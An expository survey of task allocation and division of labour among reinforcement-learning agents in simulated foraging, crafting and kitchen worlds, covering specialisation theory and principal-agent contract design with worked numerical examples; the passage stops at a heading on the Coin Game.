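# Task allocation and management among reinforcement-learning agents in simulated resource-collection and crafting worlds

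## The problem and the simulated worlds used to study it

Task allocation means deciding which agent does which task, and when. A division of labour is a pattern in which different agents keep doing different tasks over a long period. Economists and researchers who study organisations have long studied both. Computer scientists also study them, using small simulated worlds where software agents gather resources, craft items and learn what to do by trial and error. Some of these worlds also contain a manager, an agent that influences what the other agents, called workers, do through goals, advice or payments. Researchers judge the manager on the overall result.

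A simulated workplace of this kind costs little to run, and its designer controls everything in it. Its findings may not hold in a company or among AI systems doing paid work. This is a question of external validity, the extent to which a finding holds outside the setting that produced it.

### Two workers and two jobs

Suppose a project has two workers, and one must collect wood while the other collects stone. Each prefers the job it is worse at.

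| | Wood per hour | Stone per hour | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | 6 | 2 | stone |
| Worker B | 3 | 5 | wood |

When workers A and B choose their own jobs, A quarries and B cuts wood, and the project gets five items an hour. If they swapped jobs, it would get eleven. Finding the better assignment takes one comparison, because there are only two. With ten workers and ten jobs there are 3,628,800 possible assignments, but a computer can still find the best one quickly if it has the full table of each worker's output at each job. The problem gets harder when tasks depend on one another or workers get in each other's way.

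Usually nobody has the table, so a manager has to learn who can do what by watching people work, and the evidence is ambiguous. If B comes back from the quarry with one stone, B may be a poor quarryman, may have spent the hour cutting wood, or may have found the good stone already gone. Testing workers also lowers output, because they produce little while they are in the wrong job.

Even a manager who knows the table has to get the workers to accept their jobs, so the assignment with the highest output is not always worth paying for. Suppose swapping two workers' jobs would raise output by six items an hour, but each worker wants a payment to give up its favourite job. If each asks for the equivalent of two items an hour, the manager pays four to gain six, and the swap is worthwhile. If each asks for four, the manager would pay eight to gain six, and does better to leave both workers in their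 favourite jobs.

Economists call the combination of the last two difficulties a principal-agent problem, the problem of getting someone to do what you want when their interests differ from yours and their effort or ability is partly hidden. *M3RL* (Shu and Tian, 2018) combines assignment, learning and acceptance in one simulation, where a manager learns to hire workers by offering contracts. Much other research leaves out at least one of the three. When a study uses only agents that already want the team to succeed, its results provide no evidence about how to persuade agents to accept tasks.

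### Reinforcement learning, alone and in company

Reinforcement learning trains an agent through rewards. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the world (where the agents are and which items are left) and chooses an action, such as moving left. The world then moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, which is a number. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action based on what it observes. An episode is one complete run from a starting state to an end point. Training takes many episodes, during which the policy shifts towards actions that led to reward.

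What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of its rewards over time:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 13 steps away counts for about 88% of its full value and one 50 steps away for about 61%, which favors reaching rewards sooner.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step it corrects that estimate:

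Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term in brackets is the difference between the new estimate (the reward r plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the new state s′) and the old estimate. The step size α sets how far the estimate moves. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one because it can't learn the value of an action it never tries.

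Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents in a shared environment, each learning from a reward signal. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) illustrates it with a game called level-based foraging, in which robots move around a grid collecting items. Each robot and each item has a skill level. One or more robots can collect an item if they are all next to it, try to collect it at the same time, and have levels that add up to at least the item's level. Some items therefore need two or more robots.

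The designer must decide who gets the reward. Under a shared reward, every robot receives +1 whenever any robot collects anything. Under individual rewards, only the robots that took part receive something. In the textbook's own version of the game, robot i earns this for item f:

(level of f × level of i) ÷ (total level of all items × total level of the robots that collected f)

Robots with individual rewards have mixed motives. Each benefits from reaching the easy items before the others do, but needs their help with the heavy ones. An agent that pursues its own reward regardless of the team's reward is called self-interested.

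This choice strongly affects what a study can show. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the cooperative problem by its shared reward. The agents see different parts of the world and act separately, but they all receive the same reward. In the wood and stone example, a shared reward removes the preference column from the table, but the agents still have the difficult problem of working out who should do what.

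### Why learning in a group is hard

When agents share a reward, working out whose actions earned it is called the problem of credit assignment. Albrecht and colleagues describe three robots that all try to collect at the same moment, after which all three receive +1. The two on the right did the work together, while the one on the left was too weak to lift the item beside it. The left robot cannot tell this from the reward, which reinforces its failed attempt. The problem also extends backwards in time, because the reward reinforces the earlier steps that brought the left robot to its useless position.

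Individual rewards reduce this problem but do not remove it. If only the two successful robots receive +1, each still has to learn that it needed the other but not the third. One counterfactual remedy is to estimate what the reward would have been if one robot had done nothing, and to credit that robot with the difference. This requires choosing an action that counts as doing nothing, and Albrecht and colleagues point out that it is often unclear what that action should be.

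Partial observation is another obstacle. In many worlds an agent sees only its immediate surroundings, so it may cross the whole map to reach an iron deposit that another agent emptied ten steps earlier. A good policy then has to use memory of past observations as well as the current view. Partial observation also limits central planning. A planner that sees everything may find an excellent joint plan that the agents cannot carry out separately, because no single agent sees enough to know which part of the plan applies.

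Then there is the fact that everyone is learning at once. To any one agent, the others are part of the environment. The chance that action aᵢ leads from state s to state s′ depends on what the others do, and so on their policies πⱼ:

Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) ∝ Σ T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × Π πⱼ(aⱼ | s)

Here T represents the rules of the world, a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of all the other agents, the sum runs over every combination of those actions, and the product runs over the other agents. T stays the same throughout training, but the other agents' policies change, so the world's rules seem to change from agent i's position. Researchers call this non-stationarity. It weakens the mathematical guarantees for single-agent methods such as Q-learning, and most of the guarantees that remain cover only very restricted games.

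Even agents with no conflict of interest can settle on a bad arrangement for this reason. In the Stag Hunt, a standard game, two hunters who both go for the stag get 4 each. If only one goes for the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the one who hunts a hare gets 3. If both hunt hares, they get 2 each. Early in training both players act more or less at random, so hunting the stag earns about 2 on average and hunting a hare about 2.5. Each player therefore shifts towards hunting hares, which makes hares the better choice for the other.

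Controlling all the agents from one place would avoid part of this trouble, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Three foraging robots with six actions each have 216 joint actions, and five have 7,776. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists simultaneous adaptation, partial observation and the need for coordination among the field's challenges.

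### Collecting and crafting

The simulated worlds are of two broad types, resource collection and crafting. In resource collection, agents move around a map and pick up items. Agents may differ in what they can pick up, what they prefer to pick up, or how much they can carry. The order of collection matters little, except that it affects how far agents walk. Shu and Tian's version has ten items of four types, and a worker can reach any item but can dig out only the types it has the skill for.

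Level-based foraging belongs to this family, and one small experiment with it shows a division of labour appearing without a manager. Albrecht and colleagues placed two level-1 robots in the top corners of an 11-by-11 grid, with a level-1 item and a level-2 item near the middle. They trained the pair either with a single central learner, which chose both robots' moves from 36 combinations, or with a separate learner for each robot, which chose from that robot's six actions. The separate learners improved faster because they had fewer options to explore, but both methods reached the same best plan. The right robot goes straight to the large item and waits for help, while the left robot collects the small item on its way there. The plan takes 13 steps. The task is very easy, though, because there are only two robots, which see the whole map and start every episode from the same positions.

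Crafting worlds add dependencies. Making an item requires bringing ingredients to the right workstation, and some products serve only as ingredients for others. *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2016) introduced an early example, a two-dimensional "craft" world inspired by Minecraft and built for a single agent. To make an axe, the agent gathers wood, turns it into a stick at a workbench, gathers iron, and combines the two at a toolshed. Some goals also require tools that change the map. To reach gold across water, for example, the agent must first build a bridge from wood and iron.

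The agent receives a reward only when it finishes the final item. Gathering the wood and making the stick bring no reward, even though the axe requires both. For goals of four or five such stages, Andreas and colleagues found that an agent starting from random behaviour essentially never reaches the reward, so it has nothing to learn from. They gave the agent a "sketch", an ordered list of stage names with no explanation of what the names mean. An agent that learned a separate small policy for each name, and reused it wherever the name came up, completed 89% of the tasks, compared with 44% for agents that learned every task from scratch. The sketch was not enough by itself, since an agent that received it only as extra input completed 49%.

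For a manager, this structure means paying for work that brings in nothing yet. Shu and Tian made the point sharper in their own crafting world, where only top-level items have any value to the manager and each of them requires an intermediate item. (They describe the earlier world as one where every item comes directly from raw materials, which isn't quite right, as the axe shows.)

The 2016 world is still in use. *Heterogeneous Adversarial Play in Interactive Environments* (2025) reports results on an adapted version with more tasks, including making a hammer, a ladder and a flag. On the hardest group of tasks, trained human players succeeded 66% of the time and the best learning agent 31%. Larger crafting worlds have other origins. Craftax, a single-agent survival and crafting game, is inspired by Crafter and the NetHack Learning Environment. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (Al Omari, Matthews and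 colleagues, 2025) extends it to several agents.

### What a toy world makes possible

In these simulated worlds, a researcher can give a worker exactly one skill out of four, or change a whole workforce's preferences overnight, and then rerun the same month with everything else unchanged. This takes a few lines of code and is impossible in a real firm. The researcher can give workers skills that match their preferences in one run and conflict with them in the next, and attribute any difference in output beyond ordinary run-to-run variation to that change.

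Researchers can also often compare a team's result with the best possible one. The  foraging example can be solved in thirteen steps at best, so a team that takes twenty has wasted seven. Albrecht and colleagues caution that exact solutions usually can't be found in more complex environments, so researchers use estimates instead. Shu and Tian, for instance, trained a second manager that was given every worker's true skills and preferences, and used its score as an approximate upper limit.

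The same control is the main reason to doubt how far results carry over outside the simulation. Whoever writes the simulation decides that skill is a fixed property, that a preference is a number, and that a worker either delivers the item or doesn't. A manager's success under those rules shows that the problem is learnable as simulated. Albrecht and colleagues distinguish using these methods to compute good policies from using them to describe how people or animals learn, and the descriptive use needs a comparison with real behaviour, for instance in laboratory experiments. Most work on simulated managers and workers aims to compute good policies.

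Several kinds of evidence bear on the subject, and they support different kinds of claims. Mathematical theory gives exact conditions, for example for when specialists, who do a subset of the tasks, should outperform generalists, who do all of them. Its conclusions hold only as far as its assumptions do. Controlled experiments in small worlds can isolate a cause, but only within that world. The large crafting benchmarks compare algorithms on long and varied tasks, but so much happens at once that it is harder to tell why a team failed. More recently, researchers have used reinforcement learning to train organisations of language-model agents, which have roles and communication channels and work on tasks closer to office work. Studies of real teams have the least control over conditions, but they provide the only direct evidence about how people respond to being managed.

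## Theory: when specialists should beat generalists

In the wood and stone example, the workers should do different jobs because they are good at different things. Equally skilled agents don't have that reason to specialize. Two cooks who can both do everything could each make whole soups, or one could fetch ingredients while the other tends the pot. Many researchers who study teams of agents assume that splitting the work is better, but two groups have recently tried to work out when it is. One group looked at how many agents can work on the same step at once, and the other at how a team's reward depends on its members' efforts.

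### How many cooks fit at the pot

Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967, gives an upper limit on how much faster a computing job can run when several processors share it. Suppose a fraction p of the job can run on s processors at once, while the rest has to run on one. The speed-up is then at most

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As more processors share a job, the part that only one processor can do soon takes up most of the running time. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a job in which only half the work can be shared. That job can never run more than twice as fast, however many processors are added.

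To apply this to a team, the researchers who adapted the law broke a task into subtasks and asked how many agents can do each one at the same time. Call that number Bᵢ for subtask i, and let N be the size of the team. B may be low because there is only one pot, or because the way to the pot runs through a gap too narrow for two. The speed-up for the subtask is

sᵢ = min(N, Bᵢ) / min(N − 1, Bᵢ)

where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. The top line is how many members of the team can work on the subtask at once, and the bottom line is how many could if the team had one member fewer. The ratio therefore measures what the last agent to join contributes, and it equals 1 if the subtask was already full. For a team of two, the comparison is with one agent working alone.

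Now let fᵢ be the fraction of the total working time that subtask i takes, so that all the fractions add up to 1. The task parallelizability is

S = 1 / Σ (fᵢ / sᵢ)

S is the expected speed-up from two generalists who each do the whole task independently. It ranges from 1, when no subtask has room for both agents, to 2, when every subtask does. The higher S is, the less reason there is to specialise.

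Suppose a soup takes one cook 20 minutes, ten to fetch the ingredients and serve, and ten at a pot that needs constant attention. There is plenty of room for two cooks to fetch and serve. With a single pot,

S = 1 / (0.5/1 + 0.5/2) = 1.33

so two generalists finish a soup every 15 minutes on average. A second pot raises S to 2, and they finish one every ten minutes.

If the two agents specialize, one stays at the pot while the other fetches ingredients for the next soup. Once they get going, they finish a soup every ten minutes, provided that handing over takes no time. That beats the generalists in the one-pot kitchen but only equals them in the two-pot kitchen, where any delay in handing over makes the specialists slower. Their rate also depends on the two jobs taking equally long. If fetching took five minutes and cooking fifteen, the specialists would finish a soup every 15 minutes, while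 two generalists with two pots would still finish one every ten.

In the same example, though, two generalists with one pot could match the specialists' ten minutes by taking turns, with one always cooking while the other fetches. The formula leaves this out because, like Amdahl's law, it assumes that subtasks follow one another without overlapping. A low S means that generalists who each work alone will get in each other's way, but it doesn't mean that each agent should keep one job permanently.

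### What trained cooks did

The researchers tested the formula mainly in Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen where agents carry onions and tomatoes to a pot, cook soup and serve it. They first needed a way to measure how specialised a pair of agents is, and used the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let P be the share of one agent's activity that goes on each subtask, and Q the same for the other agent. Then

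JSD = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2

Here H is entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which is 0 for an agent that does only one subtask and rises as its activity spreads over more. The divergence is 0 when both agents do the same mix of work, because averaging the two mixes changes nothing, and 1 when they have no subtask in common. With two jobs, a pair that divides them 75–25 and 25–75 scores only 0.19, and one that divides them 90–10 and 10–90 scores 0.53. Two cooks who swap jobs halfway through score 0, even though they never do the same job at the same time.

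For the first experiment, the researchers generated 3,200 kitchens from 14 floor plans, with five recipes and varying numbers and positions of workstations. They trained a pair of agents in each kitchen five times, from different random starting points, and kept the pair that earned the most. Of these pairs, 74.9% were specialists, defined as having a divergence of 0.5 or more. Most pairs had a divergence near one extreme or the other.

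The kitchens' features affected specialisation roughly as the formula implies. Pairs with one pot averaged 0.77 on the specialisation measure, against 0.57 for pairs with two. Pairs in the kitchens with the worst spatial bottlenecks averaged 0.86, against 0.61 in the most open ones. Extra bowls and serving stations made no significant difference, perhaps because cooking takes much longer than picking up a bowl.

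Overall, the correlation between parallelizability and specialisation was −0.486. Agents did specialise less where generalists had more room, but S accounts for only about a quarter of the variation. Using S to sort pairs into specialists and generalists gave the right answer for 74.2% of them. Guessing "specialist" every time would have done about as well, since about three quarters of the pairs were specialists, although the sorting method weighted both groups equally and so was not designed to exploit that imbalance. The method was right for 93% of the pairs it labelled specialists but only 46% of those it labelled generalists, because agents in many kitchens specialised despite ample room for generalists.

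Kitchen size was one possible factor, because agents in larger kitchens specialised more even after the researchers controlled for bottlenecks. The second experiment therefore used only 5-by-5 grids, with six arrangements of dividers, one or two pots, and soups of one, two or three onions. The share of specialist pairs fell to 57.9% and the correlation strengthened to −0.667. A second pot cut the average divergence from 0.68 to 0.28 and raised the average reward from 14.9 to 18.9. S now sorted pairs with 90.9% accuracy on held-out test cases. This accuracy and the error rates published with it match ten right answers out of eleven, which suggests that the test set was very small and the figure is less reliable than it looks.

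The third experiment isolated the effect of kitchen size. The researchers added empty space, in seven steps, to kitchens with the same best cooking strategy. In one version the agents could explore the new space, and in the other they could not enter it, so it only enlarged the grid they observed. For three-onion soup, the best strategy was for both agents to be generalists. Pairs averaged 0.31 on the specialisation measure and earned 13.7 in the smallest kitchen, but averaged 0.75 and earned 6.7 in the largest kitchen they could explore.

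This is probably because a specialist has less to learn. An agent that only carries onions has to learn what to do in far fewer situations than one that makes the whole soup, so when exploring takes a lot of training, agents tend to settle into narrow roles before they find anything better. The evidence for this is limited. The upward trend in specialisation only just reached statistical significance, and when agents could not reach the extra space, rewards fell but specialisation showed no clear trend. For one-onion soup, size had no reliable effect on reward.

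Still, the experiment shows that trained agents may divide their labour because this is the easiest thing for them to learn, rather than because it is efficient. The same may be true of roles that emerge in other games, such as Cleanup, where some agents clean a river while others pick apples. To find out, researchers have to compare the specialists with good generalists in the same world.

### When the reward favours different behaviour

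*When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) bases its theory on the comparison between specialists and generalists. Each of N agents divides one unit of effort among M tasks. A rule T turns the agents' efforts on a task into a score for that task, and a rule U turns the task scores into one team reward. Either rule might take the sum, average, maximum or minimum.

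They then compare two teams. In the heterogeneous team, each agent can divide its effort as it likes. In the homogeneous team, all the agents must divide it in the same way, though they may choose any division, such as half and half. The heterogeneity gain is the difference between the best rewards that the two teams can get:

ΔR = R_het − R_hom

The gain can never be negative, because agents who are free to differ are also free to behave identically.

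In a simple example, two agents each divide one unit of effort between two tasks. A task's score is the larger of the two efforts on it, and the team's reward is the lower of the two task scores. If each agent puts all its effort into a different task, both tasks score 1 and the team gets 1. If the agents are identical, each puts c into the first task and 1 − c into the second, so the scores are c and 1 − c, and the lower one is at most 0.5. The gain from specializing is therefore 0.5. If the two efforts on a task add up instead, identical agents who split their effort evenly put 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 into each task and get the full reward, so the gain is 0.

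The first rule fits a search for two lost objects, where the team needs both objects and a second searcher adds nothing once someone has found the one they're looking for. The second fits shovelling two piles of sand, where it doesn't matter who moves which sand.

The answer also depends on whether agents can split their effort. If each has to pick a single task, identical agents always end up on the same one and leave the other undone. Amir and colleagues worked out the gain for nine combinations of rules. Each entry below gives the gain for two agents and two tasks, first with effort that agents can split and then with all-or-nothing effort.

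| Team reward | Task score: lowest effort | Task score: average effort | Task score: highest effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest task score | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 1 |
| Average task score | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Highest task score | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

When there are M tasks and agents can split their effort, the two positive gains become (M − 1)/M, which approaches 1 as M grows.

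In general, whether specialists should beat generalists depends on how the score changes when effort becomes more unequal. Suppose two agents put a total of one unit of effort into a task. Each can contribute 0.5, or one can do it all. If the score is the sum of the squared efforts, the even split earns 0.5 and the uneven one earns 1. Mathematicians call a rule that rewards inequality in this way Schur-convex. If the score is the sum of the square roots, the even split earns 1.41 and the uneven one earns 1, so the rule is Schur-concave. Plain addition is on the boundary between the two, because only the total effort affects the score.

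Amir and colleagues proved that a Schur-concave rule within tasks always makes the gain zero. In any division of labour, replacing each agent's effort on a task with the team's average effort on it makes the agents identical. The total effort on each task stays the same and is now spread evenly, so no task score falls.

If the rule within tasks is strictly Schur-convex, by contrast, rearranging the best plan for identical agents so that each task gets the same total effort from fewer agents raises the task scores. It also raises the team's reward, provided that the reward increases whenever any task score does. The exception is when the best plan for identical agents already puts everyone on one task, which leaves nothing to rearrange.

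The rule across tasks is the opposite. If the team is rewarded only for its best task, every agent should work on that task, and identical agents can do that well. Differences between agents help when the reward favours even coverage of the tasks. The formal proof of this rule is narrower, since it assumes that the task scores always add up to the same total. Outside that case, Amir and colleagues treat the pattern as a rule of thumb, which held up well in their experiments.

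They also applied their theory to level-based foraging, the game in which robots gather items on a grid. With two robots and two items, all of level 1, robots that behave identically go to the same item and collect one, while robots that behave differently collect both. If both items are level 2, each needs both robots, so separating gains nothing. With four robots, separating helps again because they can form two pairs. These gains are for a single moment. Over a whole episode, identical robots could still collect the items one after another, but more slowly.

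### Testing the theory, and searching for rewards

The theory concerns the best possible rewards, which learning agents may not achieve, so Amir and colleagues tested it by training teams whose agents had separate neural networks and teams whose agents shared one. They used a one-step game in which agents chose their efforts. With two agents and two tasks, the learned gain was 0.504 in a case where the theory predicted 0.5. With four agents and four tasks, it was 0.69 in the same case, against a predicted 0.75. With eight of each, some gains that should have been zero were negative, because agents with separate networks took longer to learn that they should all do the same thing and had not caught up when training ended.

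The pattern mostly held in games where agents have to move. In one, two agents steered towards two goals, and an agent's effort on a goal depended on how close it was. When only the nearest agent counted towards each goal and the team's reward depended on the worse-covered goal, agents with separate networks went to different goals, while those with a shared network headed for the midpoint, and the gain was 0.21. In a game of tag with two chasers and two escapees, rewarding the chasers only when they had caught both escapees gave the largest gain, 3.47. Rewarding the average number caught should also have favoured differences between agents, but the gain was 0.36 with a standard deviation of 1.44 across nine runs, which is weak support. In a football drill, where this kind of reward was only one part of the total, the two rules that should have favoured differences gave gains of 1.76 and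 1.18, and the two that shouldn't gave gains close to zero.

In the two-goal game, Amir and colleagues also gave the agents with a shared network a sensor that detected their teammates. As the sensor's range increased, the gain shrank and then disappeared. Agents running the same network can behave differently if they see different things, so one can notice that the other is heading left and go right. The theory addresses whether agents should act differently, not whether they need separate training or separate networks.

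Working out the gain by hand is often impossible in more complicated worlds, so Amir and colleagues also built a search method, Heterogeneity Gain Parameter Search, or HetGPS. It trains a team with separate networks and a team with a shared network in the same simulated world, and measures the difference in their returns. It then adjusts the world's settings, θ, in the direction that widens the difference:

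θ ← θ + α ∇θ [ return of the separate-network team − return of the shared-network team ]

Here α is again a step size, and ∇θ is the gradient, the direction in which the difference rises fastest. Both teams keep training as the settings change, so they adapt to the new world. Reversing the sign gives a search for worlds where shared behaviour is good enough.

In the test, HetGPS adjusted two numbers that controlled how the two-goal game combined efforts within a goal and scores across goals. Both started at plain averaging. Over 13 runs, HetGPS moved the rule within goals towards "the highest effort counts" and the rule across goals towards "the lowest score counts", as the theory predicts. It reached the same combination when Amir and colleagues started it from the opposite one, though they tried that only three times. HetGPS needs a simulator through which it can compute gradients, and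 many simulators don't allow that. Amir and colleagues suggest other search methods for those cases but have not tested them.

### What both theories leave out

Neither theory covers the effects that the other describes. Amir and colleagues reason only from the reward, and list as an open question how a world's movement rules affect the value of differences between agents. The Overcooked experiments measured that kind of effect, since adding a pot or a wall changes who can work where without changing what a soup is worth. No formula combines the two theories for a world with both a crowded workstation and a reward that favours coverage.

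Both theories assume that agents lose nothing by switching between jobs. Adam Smith listed the time workers lose in changing tasks as one of the main reasons why dividing labour raises output, so a model that omits this loss will tend to overstate how well generalists do. Both theories also assume that communication takes no time or effort. This can bias the comparison either way, because specialists need to communicate to hand work over and generalists need to do so to avoid duplicating it.

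Mieczkowski and colleagues measured part of this loss with teams of one to five language-model agents that wrote code for jobs of twenty subtasks each. Larger teams finished noticeably faster when most subtasks were independent, but extra agents barely helped when most subtasks depended on one another, as Amdahl's law implies. Even on the most parallel jobs, with the work already assigned, teams overall fell significantly short of the speedup the law allows, though teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not. When agents had to divide the work themselves, they also spent extra effort communicating and made conflicting edits. Crafting suits such teams poorly. The technology news site The Decoder reported that every multi-agent arrangement did 39 to 70% worse than a single agent on Minecraft planning tasks, because each crafting step changes the inventory that later steps rely on.

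Both theories also assume equally capable agents. Amir and colleagues chose this assumption to isolate the effect of the reward, since agents with different abilities often have to act differently whatever the reward. But it excludes a large part of the practical problem. In the wood and stone example, skill was the only reason to specialise, and Craftax-Coop, a multi-agent crafting game, gives agents fixed roles from the start. A manager of agents with different abilities has to weigh skill against crowding. If the quarry has room for only one agent and the second-best quarryman is nearly as good as the best, the best should perhaps cut wood.

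Finally, both theories assume that all agents work toward the team's success, so a cook will wash bowls all day if the best plan requires it. Real workers, and agents that pursue their own reward, may refuse a task, or accept it and then do something else.

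## Theory: what a manager should pay for when effort is hidden

A manager can offer to pay workers who would otherwise refuse or neglect a task, but must decide what to pay for. When the manager sees only the result and not the effort behind it, economists call the problem hidden action, or moral hazard. They call the manager the principal and the worker the agent. A contract sets the worker's payment for each result the manager might observe.

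### Paying for results

In *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), Bengt Holmström worked out how much is lost when an owner can't see the effort of a worker who dislikes risk. In one example, a repairman's effort makes a machine run longer on average before it breaks down, but the running time also depends on luck. If the owner could see his effort, she would pay a flat wage for an agreed amount of it, and he would bear no risk. Since she can't see it, a flat wage would give him no reason to work, so she pays him more the longer the machine runs. In the numerical version, the repairman works half as hard as he would if she could watch him, and a weighted measure of the two parties' welfare is a quarter lower.

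The best payment rule uses the result as evidence of effort. Holmström explained in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), that the worker should get a bonus for results more likely with high effort and a penalty for those more likely with low effort. An extra measurement therefore belongs in the contract only if it adds information about effort. For example, a quarryman's pay should depend partly on what the other quarrymen found, because their hauls show whether stone was scarce that day.

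A reinforcement-learning worker normally maximises its average return, so it is risk-neutral. The manager could rent out the quarry for a fixed fee and let the worker keep all the stone, which would give the worker a full incentive to work hard. But this fails if the worker can't pay the fee after a bad day. Many models therefore impose limited liability, meaning that the manager can pay the worker but can't charge it. *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (2020) traces the version in which both sides are risk-neutral to a 1983 paper by Sappington.

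To find the best contract, the manager can first work out the cheapest way to induce each possible action, then choose the action that leaves the most after payment. *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem* (Grossman and Hart, 1983) showed how to do the first step for a broad class of workers. When the worker doesn't mind risk, this step becomes a linear program, which computers can solve quickly.

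### A one-step example

Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which a worker chooses between effort and idling. Effort costs the worker 0.8 and succeeds with probability 0.9. Idling costs nothing and succeeds with probability 0.1. Success is worth 14/9 (about 1.56) to the manager, and failure is worth nothing. Without a contract, the worker idles and the manager gets about 0.16 on average.

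Suppose the manager pays b for success and nothing for failure. The worker makes the effort if

0.9b − 0.8 ≥ 0.1b

so the smallest payment that works is 1. (At exactly 1 the worker is indifferent, and the usual convention is that it then does what the manager prefers.) The manager keeps 0.9 × (14/9 − 1) = 0.5 on average, and the worker gains 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1.

A manager who could see effort would pay 0.8 for it and keep 0.6. Hidden effort costs the manager another 0.1, because an idle worker also collects the bonus one time in ten, and the contract has to make working more worthwhile than idling. This extra cost also depends on limited liability. Without it, the manager could pay 0.9 for success and charge the worker 0.1 for failure, and the worker would still make the effort but gain nothing on average.

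As a result, the manager sometimes turns down effort that would be worth more than it costs. If success is worth v, effort adds 0.8v on average and costs 0.8, so it is worthwhile whenever v is above 1. But the manager has to pay 0.9 on average to get that effort, so it pays only if v is above 1.125.

The manager's return also drops sharply if the payment is even slightly too low. The manager keeps 0.49 with a bonus of 1.01, but with a bonus of 0.99 the worker idles and the manager keeps about 0.06.

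### Adding a second step

Ivanov and colleagues place a problem like this in every state of a sequential task. At each step the manager sees the state and offers a contract, and the worker sees the contract and chooses an action. The manager sees the outcome but not the action, and the outcome determines both the payment and the next state.

The worker now has to think about the future as well as the bonus. Let Q̄(s, a) be everything the worker expects from action a in state s apart from the immediate payment, which means the cost of the action and the value of whatever follows. A contract induces action a if, for every alternative a′,

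E[payment | a] + Q̄(s, a) ≥ E[payment | a′] + Q̄(s, a′)

where E stands for the average. If success leads to better-paid work later, a smaller bonus is enough now.

In the two-step version of the example, success at the first step leads to one state and failure to another, and the worker faces the same job in both. The solution starts from the second step, where the manager pays 1 for success in either state, keeping 0.5 and leaving the worker 0.1. Because the worker gets the same from the second step whether the first succeeds or fails, the first bonus also has to be 1. Over both steps, the manager gets 1 and the worker 0.2.

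The manager could get more by threatening to offer nothing after a failure. Success at the first step would then be worth an extra 0.1 to the worker, so a first bonus of 0.9 would be enough. Ivanov and colleagues put the manager's total at 1.04, but they treat the state after a failure as worth nothing. An idle worker would still succeed there one time in ten, and including that chance brings the total to about 1.06.

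Once a failure has happened, however, the manager does better by paying 1 and keeping 0.5 than by paying nothing and getting 0.16. A worker who realises this will ignore the threat. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such empty threats because each player's policy must be a best response to the other's from every state, including states they reach only through mistakes or bad luck. A manager who can make a binding commitment in advance can do better, in a Stackelberg equilibrium.

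Ivanov and colleagues prefer the subgame-perfect version partly because learning agents make mistakes. Even a worker who tries hard fails one time in ten, and carrying out the threat then hurts both sides. For a manager who does commit in advance, *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (2024) showed that contracts based only on the current state can't achieve the best possible return when actions are hidden and the worker plans ahead.

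### Solving longer tasks

For longer tasks, Ivanov and colleagues use what they call a meta-algorithm:

1. Start with a manager that offers nothing in any state.
2. Find the worker's best policy given the manager's current one, including how the worker would respond to any other contract.
3. Find the manager's best policy given that worker.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the manager's policy stops changing.

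They proved that this finds a subgame-perfect equilibrium in at most T + 1 rounds, where T is the time step at which the task ends. Nothing follows the last step, so the first round gets the contracts for that step right. In the second round, the worker expects the correct final payments, so the manager can get the contracts right one step earlier, and so on back to the start. If the manager can see actions, one round is enough, because the manager pays the worker exactly what it loses by taking a less attractive action, which leaves the worker's prospects unchanged.

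When the task has no fixed end, the procedure can cycle through the same policies without settling on one. In the paper's example, the manager profits whenever the worker moves between two states. The manager first calculates that a bonus of 1.25 will get the worker to leave state 1. But a worker that expects this bonus on every visit has a reason to stay, because even an idle worker collects it one time in ten. Getting the worker to leave would then take a bonus of 1.65, more than the 1.5 that a move is worth, so the manager returns to its starting policy of offering nothing and the cycle repeats.

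The proof also assumes that both sides can solve their problems exactly. For cases where they have to learn from experience, Ivanov and colleagues used Q-learning with neural networks. They tested it on only three simulated projects, each with ten stages, 1,023 states, and random costs and rewards. Against a worker that always responded perfectly, the trained manager's return was about 2% below the best possible. The manager chose the right action to encourage in only about 90% of states, but the errors were probably in states that the project rarely reached or where the choice made little difference. During training, the manager also had access to the worker's value estimates, which an outside employer would not have. In M3RL, the manager has to infer from workers' behaviour what they want and can do.

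### Paying a little extra

Because paying slightly too little can do so much harm, a manager with imperfect estimates may do better to pay slightly too much. Ivanov and colleagues call this nudging. If the manager's estimate of what each action is worth to the worker could be wrong by up to E, its estimate of the difference between two actions could be wrong by up to 2E. The manager therefore sets payments so that, by its own estimates, the recommended action is better for the worker by at least 2E.

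Suppose E is 0.04 in the one-step example. The bonus must then satisfy

0.9b − 0.8 ≥ 0.1b + 0.08

which gives b = 1.1. The manager keeps 0.41 instead of 0.5, but no longer risks ending up with 0.06. Nudging gets more expensive when effort has less effect on the result. If effort raised the chance of success only from 0.5 to 0.6, the same margin would add 0.8 to the bonus instead of 0.1.

### The Coin Game

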